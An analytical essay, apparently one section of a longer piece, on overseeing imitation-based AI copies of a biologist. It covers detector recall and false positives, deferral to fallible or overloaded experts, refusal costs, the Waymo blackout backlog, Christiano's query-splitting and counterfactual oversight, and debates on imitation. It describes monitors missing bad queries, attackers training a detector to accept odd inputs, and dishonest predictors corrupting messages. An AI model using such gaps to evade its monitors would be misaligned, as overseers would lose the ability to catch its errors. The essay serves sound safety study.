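Suppose the biologist's copy receives 10,000 queries and would answer 100 of them badly. The detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 45.7%, the average for the best combined monitor in the MOOD table. It flags 46 of the bad queries and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 32% of its 145 flags are correct. The other 54 bad queries get through. Among the queries that the copy still answers, the share of bad answers falls from 1% to 0.55%.

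The 1% rate applies to familiar harmless queries. The rate can be much higher for unfamiliar ones, as it was for one of the MOOD monitors on the Swahili conversations. The table assumes a less extreme case, in which the detector flags half of the harmless queries on new subjects and 1% of the other harmless ones. Each deferral again takes ten minutes.

| Share of harmless queries that are novel | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right | Biologist's time |
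|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 145 | 46 | 32% | 24 hours |
| 5% | 388 | 46 | 12% | 65 hours |
| 20% | 1,115 | 46 | 4% | 186 hours |
| 50% | 2,570 | 46 | 2% | 428 hours |

### Refusing, or answering with a warning

Refusal takes none of the biologist's time. It suits queries where a wrong answer could do great harm and refusing would do little, such as the one about a vaccine that spreads by itself. It works badly when someone needs an answer soon. A technician who gets no reply about whether to discard a possibly contaminated batch may guess. A colleague may reword a refused question until the copy answers it, which turns an honest query into an optimised one. In a tree of copies, a refused subquestion leaves a gap that the copy above may fill with a guess.

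A warning keeps the answer available, which helps a reader who can check it. But even in the first row of the table, two-thirds of the warnings would appear on good answers. In the third row, 24 out of 25 would, so readers would have good reason to ignore the warnings.

Warnings also accumulate in a tree. In a three-level tree where each copy above the lowest level asks ten subquestions, a user's question produces 111 queries. If the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each query, independently of the others, and every copy passes warnings up, the user gets a warning on 67% of harmless questions. If the copies drop the warnings instead, the user never learns that part of the answer was doubtful.

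### Deferring to a person who can also be wrong

Deferral reduces the number of bad answers only if the biologist does better on the flagged queries than her copy would. In the first row of the table, the copy would answer 32% of the flagged queries badly. If she answers 10% badly, the number of bad answers falls from 46 to about 15. In the third row, the copy would answer only 4% badly, so the biologist, still answering 10% badly, would raise the number from 46 to about 112. She would correct most of the copy's errors but add more of her own on queries that it would have answered well.

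A 10% error rate on mostly routine questions would be high for an expert, but less surprising after 186 hours spent on false alarms. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most methods for deciding when to defer treat the expert as equally reliable at all times. They cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning.

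The standard rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Mou and colleagues let the expert's chance of being right change over time, using a network that tracks how often the expert's recent answers were correct. Suppose the biologist's copy has a 75% chance of being right on a query, while the biologist herself has an 80% chance at 9 a.m. and a 70% chance at noon. The rule defers to her at 9 a.m. and lets the copy answer at noon.

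This method did better than the standard one on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. It also needs someone to find out afterwards whether the expert was right, which could take years for a research question. If both the copy and a tired biologist are likely to be wrong, the institute may do better to hold the query until the next morning.

### What waiting costs

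Waiting has a price too, especially when other queries are waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out when a system should defer to experts who have a queue. Let h be the probability that the model's answer is right, c the cost of a wrong answer, and M the full cost of one more deferral, including the delay it causes to later queries. The best policy defers when

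c × (1 − h) > M, or equivalently when h < 1 − M/c.

If a wrong answer has a loss of 100 and an extra deferral has a loss of 20, the copy should defer whenever it is less than 80% likely to be right. If a backlog raises the loss from a deferral to 60, the copy should defer only when it is less than 40% likely to be right. It would then answer some queries in a busy week that it would have deferred in a quiet one, although they are no less dangerous.

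Losses from delay grow faster than the backlog. Suppose the biologist answers one query a day and each waiting query causes one unit of loss a day. A queue of 10 causes 55 units of loss by the time the biologist clears it, and a queue of 20 causes 210.

The system also has to estimate how reliable the model is, but it sees the right answer only when it defers. If the model's first five confident answers are right, a simple average puts its accuracy at 100%. The system may then stop deferring such queries and never discover that the true accuracy is 70%. Saketos and colleagues use a pessimistic estimate. With 10,000 queries planned, it puts accuracy at about 10% after five right answers out of five, and at about 89% after 100 out of 100. The system therefore keeps deferring until it has good evidence that the model is reliable, unless the queue gets too long.

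The setup assumes that experts always answer correctly, that all wrong answers are equally harmful, and that queries are independent. These assumptions fit the biologist's case poorly. The setup also requires the system to release the model's answer when the queue is full, whereas an institute that feared a disaster would presumably refuse to answer.

### When every system asks at once

Kosoy's rule for limiting deferrals, described earlier, assumes that asking a person can never make safe behaviour unsafe. Kosoy said in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that this assumption should be questioned. Christiano listed a related worry among the open problems, that although a single system may be able to wait safely, a common cause could make all the cautious systems stop at once.

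Something similar happened on a small scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout also caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

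CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, some allegedly blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo told the hearing that about 70 people are available at any time to assist its worldwide fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts that fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles. Seventy people are enough when requests arrive separately, but if 1,000 requests arrived at once and each took a minute, the last car would wait about 14 minutes.

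The accounts differ on the cause. CBS News reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo blames the number of requests. Either problem would make deferral fail, because deferral needs both an available person and a working connection.

The incident also shows that the default action while waiting must itself be safe. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a lane of traffic, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe state. He noticed that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, and suspects that poor handling of the queue can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

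Remedies can either add staff to answer questions or reduce the number of questions. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which would mean fewer questions. That seems sensible for traffic lights, where the company has a long record of safe crossings. It would be riskier for copies of the biologist facing a new disease, because the surge of flags would come from questions on which nobody yet had a record.

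Kosoy suggested avoiding the problem in larger systems by starting with one AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of supervising trillions of robots. One project can stop without stopping much else, although its own tree of copies could still overwhelm the people it consults.

### Splitting a query into ordinary parts

The system could also split a flagged query into pieces and send them to many copies of the oracle, as in Christiano's meta-execution. The hope is that every piece is simple enough to be safe, so the design excludes dangerous queries and no detector has to recognise them.

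Christiano offered a tentative definition of "simple". Imagine asking a well-meaning person to think up queries at random, and let μ(Q) be the probability of getting query Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q),

so a query that comes up once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest query that would make the person behave badly, and k₀ the level below which queries need no further splitting. If k₀ is smaller than k_A and the group can split everything above k₀, no copy has to read a query complex enough to be an attack.

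Splitting makes a query simpler if the same piece could have come from many different queries. Christiano's example is "When did this event happen?", which could arise while someone is working out whether the event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. He assumes that half of the imagined queries come from thinking of a larger query and picking one of its N subquestions. A subquestion Q′ then satisfies

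μ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) × Σ μ(Qᵢ),

where the sum covers all the larger queries Qᵢ that lead to Q′. Suppose N is 16 and 64 different queries of 40 bits each lead to the same subquestion. Its complexity is at most 39 bits. If only one such query leads to it, the formula guarantees no more than 45 bits, so splitting may not have helped. Each piece has to leave out at least five bits of information about the original.

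Christiano would trust a careful person with 100 million random queries, or about 27 bits in these units, but not with 10³⁰, or about 100 bits. He pictured the restricted person answering only the billion most common queries, which is about 30 bits and so slightly above the level he felt safe with. He was also sure that this definition of complexity was not yet right.

The restriction removes abilities along with dangers. Christiano considers translating a French sentence when no translator may read all of it. The translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of splitting, the group may know no French and have to rely on a dictionary. Similarly, the biologist may judge an experiment by an overall impression that she can't divide into steps. Christiano considered it an open question whether people restricted like this could still solve arbitrarily hard problems together.

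Pieces that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. One copy might answer "What does the user want?" and another "Which action would best achieve that?" Both questions are ordinary, but together they set up a search for the highest-scoring action, with the risks of any such search. Checking each question separately would give no reason to flag either.

### Learning from flagged queries, and checking the rest

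After a deferral, engineers can add the biologist's answer to the archive and retrain both the copy and the detector. One answer can be very informative. For example, her opinion of the laboratory's first result from a modern method would show whether she distrusts the laboratory or only its old method. New data also helps with unfamiliar but harmless queries that keep recurring, such as those in another language, but it does little for a query that will never come up again. If she answers in haste and makes a mistake, the copy learns it. An attacker can also teach the detector to accept a certain kind of odd query by sending enough harmless examples.

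The 54 bad queries that the detector missed would never enter the archive by this route. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes checking a random sample of the queries the system handles in use, chosen after the system has answered. Since the system can't predict which answers a person will review, the reviewed queries can't differ noticeably from the rest. Any habit that fails in use will tend to fail in the sample too, including habits based on coincidences in the original archive. Matching the queries in use matters more for the test set than for the training set, because a mismatched test set hides the harm that a mismatched training set does to the copy.

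A related post, *Human in the counterfactual loop*, describes a system that consults a person with a probability of only 0.001% per decision and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would say. One person could then oversee thousands of machines and spend a long time on each case. The consultations must be frequent enough that the person doesn't forget the job, but the post describes this as a weak constraint, because a few careful reviews a day or a month should be enough.

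Random checks give a good estimate of the average error rate but are likely to miss rare errors. If the biologist reviewed a random 2% of the 9,855 queries that the detector passed, she would spend about 33 hours, more than all 145 flagged queries would take, and find one of the 54 bad answers on average. If she sampled 300 answers and found no bad ones, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. To be as confident that fewer than one in a billion are disastrous, she would need to check about three billion answers and find no disastrous ones. The review may also come after someone has acted on the answer, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe, though it can still keep a mistake from being repeated.

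### Caution against usefulness

The institute can answer old questions by searching the archive, so it wants a copy of the biologist mainly for new ones, which are the queries that an unfamiliarity detector flags. The simulated travel agent described earlier deferred on only about 4% of requests, but those requests were always of the same kind.

Theory offers some hope that deferrals become rarer even when mistakes are permanent. The earlier paper by Plaut and colleagues compared the agent and its mentor on the same series of situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the agent's actions can permanently change which situations it meets later. The agent's shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so it performs well while needing help less often. But the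 agent must be able to apply what it learns to similar situations, and the questions that matter most in research may resemble few earlier ones.

If the copy kept learning as the biologist does, it might handle such questions without her. AI safety researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes debated in 2025 whether imitation can produce a copy that keeps learning. Wyeth had proposed an alignment plan that depends on faithful imitations of people. Byrnes accepted that imitation could capture a snapshot of a person, but argued that it could not capture how that person works out new things over weeks and months. He thought replacing a person with such a snapshot would be a huge step backwards in ability. Wyeth replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too.

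Byrnes proposed a test based on AlphaZero, a program that improves at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero would be trained to grandmaster level, a rating of 2,500, with versions saved along the way. A second model, trained on those versions, would then have to continue the improvement to 3,500, far beyond any human, without changing its weights. Byrnes was sure that this would fail. Wyeth agreed at first, but thought a future imitation system could do it if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero needs.

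They also disagreed about the obvious remedy of training the copy by imitation and then letting it learn from experience. Byrnes argued that the original safety argument would no longer apply. A Pac-Man program trained on players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it then learned from its score. Wyeth did not want a second training goal, and hoped for better algorithms that imitate people over longer periods, including how they learn. He mainly feared systems that generalise well to new situations, and saw no reason for imitation to lag far behind other methods once such systems existed. Byrnes answered that other methods can succeed where there is nothing to imitate. For example, AlphaZero could have learned Go even if nobody had ever played it.

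Byrnes developed the argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). In the discussion, he imagined a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra, but which is given textbooks on the subject and can write itself notes. The model passes the whole text through a fixed number of layers to write each word, and within those layers it would have to make sense of matrices before it could understand anything built on them. Its notes don't help, because they are only more text that it can't understand. But a student in the same position slowly changes her brain as she studies, so a page that baffled her in the first week makes sense in the sixth.

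One commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations that its own early layers could interpret quickly, and added that much useful research needs few wholly new concepts. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, and successes by models trained partly through reinforcement learning don't settle the dispute, which is about imitation alone. For the institute, what a flag on a new subject means depends on who is right. If Byrnes is right, the copy can't give the answer that the biologist would reach after six months of study, and deferring means waiting six months for her to reach it.

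### Strong systems from weak imitations

A tree of copies might find an answer that no single copy could, though Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined people who each live for one day, start with arithmetic and can reach algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks that has no simple everyday metaphor. They could carry out the steps of a program that invents it, but then none of them would understand what the program as a whole was doing, and their good intentions would not influence it.

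Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He planned to build the group without any harmful search inside it, and to add ability only in ways that didn't introduce any. He thought even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he wanted to settle the disagreement with experiments on simpler tasks.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, playing Go so much like a particular master that scholars couldn't tell the difference is harder than beating that master. A system able to imitate people exactly might therefore already be dangerously capable, while a cruder imitation might lose the safety that made imitation attractive. He would worry little about a copy that behaved exactly like the biologist but was slightly less clever, but a copy that merely seemed human to an observer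 could be harmful in ways the observer wouldn't notice. Christiano did not expect perfect imitation either, and hoped to use other safeguards so that a copy's mistakes would make it less competent without making it harmful.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how much checking would be needed. Yudkowsky considered a group that sends a quadrillion messages, where a dishonest predictor needs to corrupt only a billion of them. He estimated that exposing such predictors among a million candidates would take about 14 million comparisons, each with a real person who thinks for a day. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor.

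They agreed that a system a million times slower than its competitors would be useless, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless. Deferring a small share of queries can cause a tenfold slowdown. If a copy answers in one second and the biologist takes ten minutes, deferring 1% of queries to her makes the average answer seven times slower, and deferring 1.5% makes it ten times slower, even if she is always free.
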